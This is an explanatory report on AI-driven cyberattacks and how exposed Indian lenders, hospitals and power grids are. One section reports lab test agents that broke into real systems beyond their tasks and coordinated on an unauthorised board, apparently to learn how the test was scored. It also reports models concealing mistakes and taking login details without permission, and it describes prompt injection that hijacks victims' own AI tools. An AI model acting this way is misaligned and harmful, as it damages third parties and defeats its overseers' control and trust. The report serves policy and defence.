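On 5 December the FBI extended its warning from ARTEX to all such tools, and said that attackers were using them against governments, police forces and critical infrastructure around the world. It did not name the targets or the groups responsible (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). It also gave no number of incidents, so the warning does not show how large the problem is. Other cases suggest that the harm can go beyond stolen data. Some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days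 after an AI-powered hack, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

### Labs' agents that went beyond their tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had intended it. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its strongest models, with their safeguards reduced, in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained login details, found a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's live systems. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated afterwards, found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The main purpose of the attack seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

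Other labs soon reported similar cases. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had disregarded signs that their surroundings were real. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. In September, The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that Google's model had done the same. The intrusion into the Australian health data portal was another case.

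Even AISI, a government safety tester, had such an incident. It gave agents internet access during a hacking test to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents used it against real systems and people. Schwab and colleagues count nineteen unsanctioned actions across ten runs. AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

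People disagree about how to interpret these cases. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the OpenAI models did what OpenAI had told them to do, which was to find complicated ways through a computer system, and they reject the popular description of the models as having "gone rogue". They attribute the failures to humans, because OpenAI had turned safeguards off and had not isolated the test properly. If they are right, better containment would prevent most such incidents.

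They are right that better isolation would have prevented the break-in, but saying the agents "did what they had been told" is too generous. OpenAI had not asked them to attack another company or to coordinate on a hidden message board. In September it disclosed six more cases of unexpected behaviour. According to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), these included models concealing mistakes and acquiring login details without permission. Containment also has to work every time, at every lab, and the company that gets broken into has no say in how well a lab in California contains its agents.

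### AI tools turned against their owners

An attacker may be able to use an AI agent that the victim already runs. Companies give AI tools access to email, code and internal systems, and whoever gains control of such a tool can use the same access. One method is to plant instructions in a document or web page that the tool will read. This can work because language models cannot reliably distinguish their owner's instructions from instructions in the text they are reading.

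The largest known case is the theft of about 6.3 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, which the FBI blamed on North Korea. According to Binance's investigation, the attackers spent months preparing, with steps that included sham job interviews, and hijacked one of the exchange's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the attackers could have done the rest without AI (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*).

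Programmers' tools are exposed in the same way. Attackers have planted harmful code in shared software collections, where AI coding agents pick it up and carry it into other programs. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the effects may take weeks or months to appear.

Hijacking, in which an intruder takes over the victim's AI tools, is the only route to harm that requires the victim to have adopted AI. Rapid adoption in India therefore carries a security risk, though a bank can reduce it by limiting what its tools may do without a person's approval.

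### The newest test

AISI published its newest result on 1 December 2026. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. An American security firm helped design the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The company's office, management and research systems are separate. The protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that watches each machine for attacks, and a special workstation for administrators. A model starts with a connection to the network but no login, and has to gain administrative control of the research systems.

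AISI planted a series of weaknesses in its older tests, but not in Zero Energy. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test. GPT-6.2 Astra might still fail some of the time, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty.

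The median run on AISI's hardened cyber range took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this kind of original research in its earlier tests.

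The test was in some ways easier than a real attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. Nobody was defending the network, one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked fixes from September onwards. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to hack their way to. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do once it is partly inside a network than of whether it can break in from the internet.

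Other features probably made the test harder. The network was small and tidy, without the forgotten servers and careless users that help real attackers. AISI also did not give the models human guidance or much larger budgets. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

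Two other assessments of GPT-6 Astra fit this reading. OpenAI says the model meets its Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports success in every shorter exercise on network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws. But the model's attacks on fully hardened targets failed, and it was hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection (52% success against 51%).

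### Open-weight models and the speed of progress

AI agents became better at attacking computer networks very quickly in 2026. In March the NCSC reported that the best public models could complete just over half of a simulated attack on a company, nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65, and no public model completed the attack. In April Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI test with a small, weakly defended company network. Less than eight months later, AISI reported that models had solved a much harder test.

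AISI has also measured progress by the length of the tasks that the best models can complete four times out of five, where length is the time a human expert would need. In February AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or increased almost sixfold each year. Mythos Preview and another model released that spring then exceeded the trend.

The ability of open-weight models matters more for ordinary criminals, because no lab can cut off the people who use these models. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a new Chinese open-weight model, shortly before its release for download. They used The Last Ones, a test attack with 32 steps across about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached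 28.5, according to CAISI (2026). The best open-weight model a month earlier had reached step 11.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, and the two best American models did so in six and seven. Ten runs are too few to measure success rates precisely, and Kimi K3's true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps completed is therefore a better comparison. An attack that stops at step 17 can still do harm, because the intruder may already control several machines.

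The two institutes also asked Kimi K3 to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing. The strongest models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Open-weight models are catching up with closed models faster than before. AISI found that open-weight models of mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months in 2025. A long simulated attack cost only about $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. Haigh is extrapolating from a few releases, however, and AISI had warned that its measurement did not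 predict whether open-weight models would repeat the larger jumps of the spring.

### What the tests leave out

The biggest omission from The Last Ones is people defending the network. A model that tries one password after another is easy to detect, but the test doesn't penalize it for setting off an alarm. In a well-run bank, a security team might notice within minutes and disconnect the machine. Irregular's result on evasion suggests that the models are still weak at avoiding detection.

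However, noise helps defenders only if someone is monitoring the network. A typical Zero Energy run that began at six in the evening would finish at about half past nine the next morning, so a hospital with no IT staff at night might not learn of the attack until it was over. Attacks with ARTEX are noisy too, but the FBI says their speed leaves defenders little time to coordinate a response. It now wants defenders to automate basic containment, such as cancelling stolen login details and isolating machines, and have staff review it afterwards (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

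The tests also provide little evidence about attacks on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Zero Energy and The Last Ones both simulate office networks. To cut off a city's electricity, an AI agent has to get from the office network to the control system and then understand the equipment at that site, some of which may be decades old and unlike anything in its training data. A wrong command might also trip a safety device and alert the operators. AISI has one test that simulates an attack on industrial controls, Cooling Tower. Mythos Preview solved it in three of ten attempts, so these obstacles don't always stop a model, but a simulation of one plant provides little evidence about power grids in general.

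A real attacker also needs access to a capable model. The labs try to block requests for help with attacks, and the spies in Anthropic's case had to deceive the model. Their success shows that these safeguards can fail, but the safeguards may still slow attackers down or expose them.

### Old weaknesses and new attackers

Sceptics argue that AI has not changed the nature of the problem. The NCSC dealt with 337 incidents in the year to August 2026, and most of the successful attacks exploited familiar weaknesses. It observed no use of AI that made a new class of attack possible, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026). ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* (2026) reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ordinary ways: a flaw in a public-facing application, a deceptive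 message, misuse of a valid account, or a flaw in a remote-access service.

Cases with agents look much the same. CISA, the American agency for cyber defence, has responded to "numerous" incidents involving tools like ARTEX. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says that the tools increase the speed and scale of attacks but change neither the attackers' techniques nor the flaws they target. The NCSC found the tools exploiting weaknesses such as default passwords, leaked login details and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. If so, a hospital that fixes these weaknesses can stop most attacks, whether or not an AI model is behind them. Woodward and Rogoyski add that labs have commercial reasons to advertise how dangerous their models are.

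This is good advice about defence, but it does not show that the danger is small. Many networks with default passwords have been spared only because no competent attacker had time to target them. If agents can do the work, the same weaknesses will lead to many more break-ins. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, makes this argument himself, warning of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents because attackers can now find old weaknesses on a huge scale, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*.

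The NCSC's figures are also already out of date, because they stop at the end of August, when attackers had only just begun to use ARTEX. Woodward and Rogoyski wrote that AI does not yet create access where an organisation's basic security is sound. Zero Energy is the first strong evidence against that, because its designers had taken care over security. The router mistake and the missing fixes could count against this evidence, but real organisations make such mistakes too, and few install every fix at once. The NCSC now advises patching within hours rather than days, which even well-funded companies will find difficult.

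The labs may exaggerate in their announcements for commercial reasons. This concern applies much less to AISI, CISA and the FBI, which do not sell models, and it does not apply to the 162 organisations that intruders entered through their backup provider.

The sceptics' evidence is least reassuring for organisations that cannot afford basic security. techUK reports that the NCSC expects well-funded organisations to gain the most from AI in cyber defence, while those with old technology and little money fall behind and become more attractive targets. A district hospital with one IT technician and a ten-year-old server can follow very little of the standard security advice.

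## How exposed banks, hospitals and power grids are

Criminals break into banks to steal and into hospitals to extort a ransom, while most known attacks on power grids came from groups working for governments. AI agents have already helped criminals rob Indian lenders. For hospitals and grids, nearly all the evidence comes from attacks that didn't use AI. Those attacks show how much damage an intruder can do, but not how often an AI agent would succeed.

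### How thieves take money from Indian lenders

Indian banks accept payment instructions from thousands of smaller companies. Many are non-banking financial companies (NBFCs), which make loans but do not offer ordinary current accounts. Suppose an NBFC approves a loan of 200,000 rupees (a little over 2,000 dollars) to a shopkeeper in Nagpur. The NBFC's software sends a payment instruction to its bank through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send instructions to another. The bank recognises the NBFC as a partner and pays the shopkeeper within seconds. It does not see the loan file, so it cannot tell whether the loan exists.

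Thieves have learned to send such orders themselves. Delhi police described a typical theft to the newspaper that published The Indian Express' *12 NBFCs lose over Rs 65 crore in three months*:

1. The thieves get malicious software into the lender's systems through a flaw in its public app.
2. For seven or eight days the software collects details of loans that the lender has approved but not yet paid out, and learns the commands for paying them.
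3. The thieves replace each borrower's account number with that of a mule account, a bank account that criminals use to receive stolen money.
4. They rent a server from the cloud company that hosts the lender's website. The lender's firewall trusts that company's addresses, so the payment command passes as routine and the bank pays at once.
5. Accomplices withdraw the money or turn it into cryptocurrency.

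Many small lenders compare their payments with their loans only once a week or fortnight. By the time a borrower complains that the loan never arrived, the money is gone.

In October, CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency team, described a variant in which the thieves steal the lender's bank login details and send the order from the lender's own servers. Financial Express' *NBFCs lose over Rs 300 cr in cyberattacks* quotes its warning that this bypasses the lender's checks on the customer's identity, the balance and the existence of a loan. In both versions, the weakness is that a computer accepts an order because of where it came from.

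One of the first known victims, Hero FinCorp, lost 120 million rupees on 17 August 2026 in more than 300 transfers. By early November, 12 lenders in and around Delhi had lost over 650 million rupees. A police officer told The Indian Express that lenders across the country had filed more than 150 complaints in three months, with total losses above 3 billion rupees (a little over 30 million dollars).

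That is a lot of money for small companies, but it is a small share of India's losses to cybercrime. People and companies reported about 561 billion rupees of cyber fraud over the three financial years to March 2026, according to home ministry data in Mint's *Central cyber security agency warns banks, fintech firms of frauds*. That averages about 47 billion rupees a quarter, and the thefts from NBFCs equalled about 6% of that. Most of the rest is ordinary deception, such as callers pretending to be police.

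### How much of this was AI

The official wording became firmer over the autumn. On 9 October CERT-In wrote of "the possible use of AI-assisted offensive tooling". On 3 November the home ministry's cybercrime centre, I4C, and CERT-In warned in a joint alert that criminals were attacking banks, NBFCs and financial technology companies "with the help of Artificial Intelligence (AI) agents" (quoted in Free Press Journal, *I4C, CERT-In Warn Banks And Fintech Firms Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks*). The attackers got in through unpatched software and badly configured servers, then deleted records.

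A day later CERT-In named the attacker Crafty Falcon and listed its tools: ARTEX, PentAGI, Cairn and CyberStrikeAI, all publicly available. The tools write attack scripts for each target and adjust them to its responses. The Indian Express' *CERT-In flags ‘Crafty Falcon’ AI hacking campaign targeting Indian fintech firms* adds that the attackers changed their internet addresses within hours or days and deliberately returned to companies that had fixed only some of the flaws. They also chose the festive season, when fewer people were watching.

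There is less published evidence about individual thefts. Police have linked a named AI tool to one theft, in October, when someone used CyberStrikeAI to send commands to a lender that lost 30 million rupees, or 1% of the national total. The true share is probably much higher, because CERT-In based its findings on incident reports from many kinds of financial company. But CERT-In has not said which thefts or how much money it attributes to Crafty Falcon.

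Several other incidents from the same weeks have no established link to AI:

- Two Mumbai lenders lost about 2 million dollars from accounts at ICICI Bank on 8 and 9 October, in more than 700 transfers, according to a police complaint described in VCCircle's *RBI tightens cyber checks on lenders after spate of hacks* (2026).
- Spandana Sphoorty, which makes very small loans, lost about 78 million rupees on Sunday 1 November. The money went to 82 accounts, as Business Standard's *Spandana Sphoorty reports ₹7.8 crore cyber fraud involving 82 accounts* reports.
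- State Bank of India, the country's largest bank, is investigating how the details of about 3,900 customers leaked.

The methods in the first two resemble Crafty Falcon's, but people can use them too. In August 2018 criminals without AI agents stole about 940 million rupees from Cosmos Bank, a cooperative bank in Pune. They tampered with its card system, and accomplices with cloned cards then emptied cash machines in 28 countries within hours. Robbing that one bank took a large, well-organised gang. An agent makes it practical to target many small lenders, each worth much less.

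Thieves who use agents still need accomplices to supply mule accounts and collect the cash. All 20 people arrested by Delhi police over the 12 local cases had helped to create or obtain such accounts, and police seized 180 million rupees before it left the accounts. If agents make break-ins easy, mule accounts may become the main limit on how much thieves can steal, and banks can detect those accounts without understanding AI.

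CERT-In has also described intrusions by AI agents that no criminal was directing. In an advisory of 15 October, it said that agents under test had gone beyond their assigned tasks and entered the live systems of several Indian organisations. The organisations had not noticed. Officials in India, which has no frontier lab, learned of the incidents only because OpenAI and Anthropic, the frontier labs whose agents were involved, disclosed them, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers*. CERT-In has not named the organisations or said whether any of them was a bank, a hospital or a power company.

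### The finance ministry and the Reserve Bank

The government started worrying about AI attacks on banks well before these thefts. On 23 April, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman called in bank heads. Mint reported that she described the threat from the latest models as unprecedented, told the banks to report suspicious activity immediately, and asked their industry association to organise a joint response. She also wanted banks and CERT-In to share threat information in real time.

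The Reserve Bank of India, which supervises banks and non-banking financial companies, followed on 27 April with an advisory that gave banks two months to review their defences. *RBI asks banks to assess AI risk gaps* (Kawale and Panda, 2026) reports that the regulator wanted a board-approved assessment of the gaps and a plan with deadlines for closing them by the end of June. Companies also had to test their own systems with AI. Many boards were still trying to understand the problem. In Financial Express' *Review cyber risks in 2 months*, Piyush Dalmia of the consultancy McKinsey said that a flaw that once took two months to discover might now take two hours.

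On 5 June, Reserve Bank deputy governor Swaminathan J said the bank was fully prepared for both conventional and AI-related threats, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI*. The theft from Hero FinCorp came ten weeks later. The Reserve Bank may well have been prepared, but that does little to protect a lender that has not fixed its servers. A consultant to large banks told Reuters in October that companies were slow to implement existing rules, according to a report carried by VCCircle.

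The Reserve Bank's newer measures are more specific. An advisory of 16 November told banks to stop assuming that a partner's request is genuine. Business Standard's *RBI asks lenders to tighten API security amid rising cyberattack risks* reports that banks should check the receiving account before paying, limit how many requests a partner can send, change the partner's digital keys regularly and compare records more often. Non-banking financial companies that connect to a bank must also pass a security audit at least once a year. Jagran's *आप भी करते हैं ऑनलाइन पेमेंट* reports that existing partners have until 3 February 2027 to comply.

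The limits will probably help more than the audits, because they work even when a break-in succeeds:

maximum loss = limit on transfers per hour × hours until someone notices

With a limit of 1 million rupees an hour, a lender could lose 336 million rupees if it checks its records every fortnight, but only about 1 million if it checks every hour. A yearly audit does not reduce either loss and may be out of date within weeks. In May, CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) similarly told organisations that they can no longer rely on periodic assessments alone.

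Attackers are already adapting, though. On 20 November CERT-In reported fraud at suppliers to financial companies and at technology companies that handle government-linked payments. The attackers first altered business records or approvals, then let the normal payment process run, according to Khaleej Times' *India cyber agency warns of unauthorised payment transactions* (2026). Comparing payments with records does not catch a theft if the thief has changed the records to match.

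### One supplier and three hundred banks

A bank can also fail because of a problem at one of its suppliers. Small Indian banks rarely run their own computer systems, and many hire the same supplier to do it. C-Edge Technologies, a joint venture of State Bank of India and Tata Consultancy Services, served cooperative banks and regional rural banks. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, hit its systems at the end of July 2024.

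The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's shared payment systems, cut C-Edge off to stop the infection spreading. Customers of nearly 300 banks then could not withdraw cash from machines or pay through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which Indians use for everyday payments. Service returned within about a day. The security company CloudSEK traced the attack to a badly configured server at one of C-Edge's partners, so the weakness was two companies away from the banks. No public account of the attack mentions AI.

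The isolation kept UPI running for everyone else, and the affected banks handled only about 0.5% of India's payments by volume. But it took payments offline for every customer of those banks, even where the bank had no security problem of its own. The disruption could still be serious for a customer with no other account, such as a farmer who banks only with a rural cooperative.

Kawale and Panda quote an industry executive who says that UPI is safer than the open internet because only approved members can connect and engineers routinely fix flaws. That is a fair defence of the central system, but it applies less well to the members' own systems, because an intruder who takes over an approved member is already inside the network. According to LatestLY's *Adopt Risk-based Supervision, Zero-trust Approach to Curb Cyberfrauds*, the Reserve Bank warned in its June 2025 financial stability report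 that the financial sector depended on a few big IT and cloud suppliers and that a weakness in one could spread quickly.

AI agents would make this kind of failure more likely mainly by helping attackers search for weak points. CloudSEK found the weak server after the attack because it knew where to look. An attacker with many agents could examine every supplier's partners beforehand and choose the one whose failure would stop the most banks. No attack has yet caused a long outage at the payments corporation itself, but one would be far worse than the C-Edge outage, since UPI carries more than 20 billion payments a month and many people no longer keep much cash.

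### What a hospital loses when its computers stop

On the morning of 23 November 2022, staff at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS) in Delhi, India's best-known public hospital, found that they could not open patient records. Ransomware had encrypted about 1.3 terabytes of data on five servers. AIIMS sees thousands of outpatients a day, and for about two weeks staff registered them, ordered tests and returned results on paper.

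The government later told parliament that the intruders had succeeded because the network was improperly segmented. Segmentation means dividing a network into parts so that someone who breaks into one cannot reach the others. In a hospital without it, a receptionist's computer, the laboratory system and the patient database may be directly connected to each other. AIIMS recovered its records because one backup server was not affected by the attack.

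Nobody has published a count of patients harmed by the AIIMS attack, but there is much better evidence from an attack in London. On 3 June 2024 a criminal group called Qilin attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several large hospitals there. The hospitals still had their own computers, doctors and operating theatres, but without quick blood tests they could not safely do much of their work. The two worst-affected hospital groups postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures.

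Surgeons also need to know a patient's blood group before a transfusion. When matching slowed, the hospitals used more type O blood, which doctors can give without knowing the patient's group, and the health service had to appeal for donors across England. In June 2025 King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. A review listed the long wait for a blood test result as one of several contributing factors.

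In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), the health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay studied deaths among older, publicly insured patients across the United States who were already in hospital when a ransomware attack began. Normally about three in a hundred such patients die in hospital, but during an attack about four in a hundred did. The exact increase is uncertain because there were few attacks, and the effect may be different in India. Staff at Indian public hospitals used paper records more recently, so they may find it easier to return to them, but these hospitals have fewer spare beds nearby to send patients to.

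None of these attacks is reported to have involved an AI agent. In the clearest AI case in health, an experimental OpenAI model broke into an Australian government health data portal. The incident affected data but did not stop anyone's treatment. CERT-In's blueprint lists healthcare among the sectors with elevated exposure to AI-assisted attacks, but gives no Indian cases.

Cheap agents could still make small hospitals worth attacking. An agent could also search for backups overnight and delete them before encrypting any files, which would have left AIIMS in a far worse position. This is a guess about what attackers will choose to do, though ransomware groups already try to destroy backups by hand.

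Clinics that still keep records on paper are safe from these risks, but the Indian government has good reasons to want fewer of them. Its digital health programme has created more than 700 million health accounts that can link a person's records across hospitals, so patients of clinics that join don't have to carry folders of old test results. Each clinic that joins also gives attackers another way into the network.

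### Why medical devices stay unpatched

A hospital can install a software fix on an office laptop in minutes. Updating a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner takes much longer, even though its computer may run a similar version of Windows. When Microsoft publishes a fix, the scanner's manufacturer has to check that it does not disturb the software that controls the magnet or builds the image. The manufacturer then prepares its own update, and an engineer may have to visit the hospital to install it. The hospital has to cancel a morning of scans during the installation.

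Hospitals usually have to go through the manufacturer to update a scanner's software. If they change it themselves, they may lose the warranty and become responsible for how the scanner works afterwards. Testing and scheduling cause most of the delay. People often blame regulators, but the US Food and Drug Administration says that manufacturers generally do not need a new approval for routine security fixes.

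The problem is worse for older equipment, because a scanner can work well for 15 years, while Microsoft typically supports a version of Windows for about ten. After that, there may be no fix. India imports most of its advanced medical equipment and has a large trade in refurbished machines. The original makers may be far away and have little interest in updating them.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows how much damage slow patching can allow. WannaCry was a self-spreading program that locked computers around the world through a flaw in Windows. Although Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, the program disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England and infected scanners and blood-testing equipment as well as ordinary computers. Britain's cyber agency now recommends patching within hours.

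A hospital that cannot patch a scanner can still isolate it. The scanner only needs to send images to one server, so a firewall can block all its other connections, including those to the internet and the payroll system. AIIMS lacked this segmentation. It costs less than new scanners but requires someone who knows what every device on the network does, and many district hospitals employ no such person.

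### The barrier around the grid

A power company runs an office network for email, billing and payroll, and an operational technology network that measures voltages and opens or closes circuit breakers, the large switches that connect power lines. In India, substations send their readings to load despatch centres, which balance supply and demand for each state, five regions and the whole country. Operators at these centres can see a line overloading and order someone to act, or in many places act remotely themselves.

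Engineers at power companies try to keep an intruder in the office network from reaching the circuit breakers. A common design puts a small buffer network between the office network and the equipment that controls the breakers, with a firewall on each side, so nothing passes straight through. An engineer who needs to reach a substation first logs in to a guarded machine in the buffer, and only that machine can connect to the substation. Some companies use a data diode, a cable with a light transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so readings can come out but no command can go in.

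Keeping control systems on a separate network has protected them from malware at least once in India. In 2019 malware infected a computer at the Kudankulam nuclear power plant in Tamil Nadu. The plant's operator confirmed the infection but said the computer was on the administrative network, which was separate from the reactor controls.

The barrier is often weaker than it looks in the drawings, because people have reasons to connect across it. The billing department wants readings from the substations. The company that made the turbine wants remote access to diagnose faults without sending someone. A technician brings in a laptop that was on hotel wi-fi the night before. Small solar and wind farms may have no staff on site, so their owners manage them over the internet.

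Smart meters give attackers another way to cut off power. India plans to install about 250 million, which power companies can use to disconnect customers remotely when their prepaid credit runs out. Someone who took over the system that sends the disconnection commands could cut off many homes without attacking a substation. The meters are still worth installing because they would save the companies a lot of money in unpaid bills, but that system should be protected and the number of homes it can disconnect in an hour should be limited.

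### Ukraine, Mumbai and Poland

The first cyberattack known to have caused a blackout took place in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. Months earlier, employees of regional power companies had opened infected email attachments. The intruders stole passwords from the office networks and used them to enter the control systems through the companies' remote access. They then moved the pointers on operators' screens and opened breakers at about 30 substations while the operators watched. Around 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours.

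The attackers also disabled equipment so that operators could not close the breakers remotely, and flooded a telephone line so that customers could not report the outage. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Western governments attribute the attack to Russian military intelligence. A skilled team needed more than half a year to prepare an outage of a few hours, which helps to explain why such attacks are rare. The team spent much of that time studying unfamiliar systems, which an AI agent might do much faster.

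Mumbai's blackout of 12 October 2020 is weaker evidence. Trains stopped, hospitals switched to generators, and some suburbs had no power for much of the day. In February 2021 the American security company Recorded Future reported that a group it linked to China had targeted ten Indian power organisations, including four of the five regional load despatch centres. Newspapers connected this with the blackout, and Maharashtra's home minister said a police report pointed to possible sabotage.

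Recorded Future called the link between the intrusions and the blackout unsubstantiated. The union power minister blamed human error, and engineers said that transmission lines into the city had tripped in succession and that the scheme that should have separated Mumbai from the failing grid did not work. Rival parties ran the union and state governments, so neither was neutral. The technical explanation is better because it accounts for the blackout without an attacker. The intrusions still matter, because a foreign group with access to the load despatch centres might use it during a crisis. In 2022 Recorded Future reported more intrusions, at seven or more state centres near the disputed border with China, and the power minister said the attempts had failed.

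A cyberattack on Poland on 29 December 2025 did less damage than the attackers intended. They got into about 30 wind and solar sites and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million people. According to CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, they entered through firewalls that lacked a second login step, and some of the control equipment still had its factory password. They damaged the equipment that grid operators used to monitor and control the wind and solar sites remotely, but the turbines and panels kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked a program meant to destroy data.

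Researchers disagree about which Russian group was responsible. CERT Polska suspected that a language model wrote the main part of another destructive program, which the attackers used against a manufacturing company the same day. Even if it did, people appear to have run the attack.

The attack in Poland is relevant to India because it targeted small, unattended sites with weak passwords rather than a well-guarded control room. India has more than 100 gigawatts of solar power, much of it in scattered sites. AI agents are good at the repetitive work of breaking into many such sites, and disconnecting many of them at once could disturb the grid as much as losing a big power station. However, equipment varies from site to site, and the attack in Poland caused no blackout even though it hit 30 sites.

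### India's rules for the power sector

India's Central Electricity Authority, the government's technical body for the power sector, issued detailed security guidelines for power companies in October 2021. These require companies to isolate operational technology completely from any internet-facing system, appoint a senior security officer and buy equipment from trusted sources. Staff who have to move data between the two kinds of system must use an approved device, scan it and keep a log. The Central Electricity Regulatory Commission's 2023 grid code also has a chapter on cybersecurity, and the Authority published a draft of fuller regulations in 2024.

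These rules are strict on paper. Complete isolation would have stopped the Ukrainian attack, which came in through remote access, but it is hard to apply to smart meters and remotely managed solar farms, which need outside connections to work. When companies cannot follow a rule to the letter, they make exceptions, and security then depends on how carefully they make each one.

India's electricity distribution companies are also short of money. Most belong to state governments, and together they had accumulated losses of around 7 trillion rupees by March 2024, so they buy transformers before network monitoring. The Reserve Bank can threaten a careless lender with a fine or the loss of its licence, but no regulator can close the only company that supplies a state with electricity.

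### Which sector is likeliest to suffer, and which would suffer most

Small lenders are the most likely victims of AI agents, which are already attacking them. They hold money that a thief can move in seconds, they have common security weaknesses, and an agent can try hundreds of lenders. Big banks are less likely to lose money through their own systems, but they can lose it through partners or suppliers.

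Hospitals come second. Their defences are often worse than a lender's, and criminals have attacked them for years. But an Indian public hospital has little money for a ransom and cannot easily approve one quickly, so it is a less attractive target than an NBFC. Power grids come last because an attacker earns nothing directly from a blackout and must understand specialised equipment to cause one. That ranking could change suddenly in a war or border crisis, which would give a hostile government a reason to use access it had gained years before.

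Ranking them by severity roughly reverses the order. On 31 July 2012 an ordinary grid failure cut power to areas of India where about 620 million people lived. Most had power again within a day. In a longer blackout, hospitals would run out of diesel, mobile phone towers would stop when their batteries ran down, and people would be unable to pay by phone. If an attacker destroyed large transformers, replacing them could take a year or more. No cyberattack has caused damage near that scale, and one is much more likely to cut power for a few hours.

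An attack on one hospital harms relatively few people but can kill some of them within days. A theft from a lender mostly costs its owners or insurer money. But a week-long failure of a national payment system such as UPI would probably do more harm than any attack on a single hospital, because workers could not collect wages and shops could not restock.

The order by likelihood is less certain than it looks, because thefts are easier to notice than other intrusions. A lender eventually sees that its money is missing, but a hospital may never learn that someone has copied its records, and a load despatch centre may not detect an intruder who only watches. The organisations in CERT-In's October advisory missed the agents in their own networks. So the lack of known Indian cases in hospitals and grids is partly due to poor detection.

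Even visible failures can be hard to explain, as the argument over Mumbai showed. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a claim spread online that hackers had disabled 70% of India's grid. The Indian government denied it, and people could check whether they had power, but they have no similarly simple way to tell whether an intruder has entered a control system and not yet acted.

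## Whether a slower frontier would make exposed countries safer

An Indian hospital or lender can avoid an attack by fixing a weakness before anyone exploits it. Whether slower AI development would give it more time to do so depends on whose models slow down and when defenders can start repairs. People who want a slowdown usually assume it would, while people who want India to concentrate on adoption often assume it would make little difference.

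### The case that delay helps

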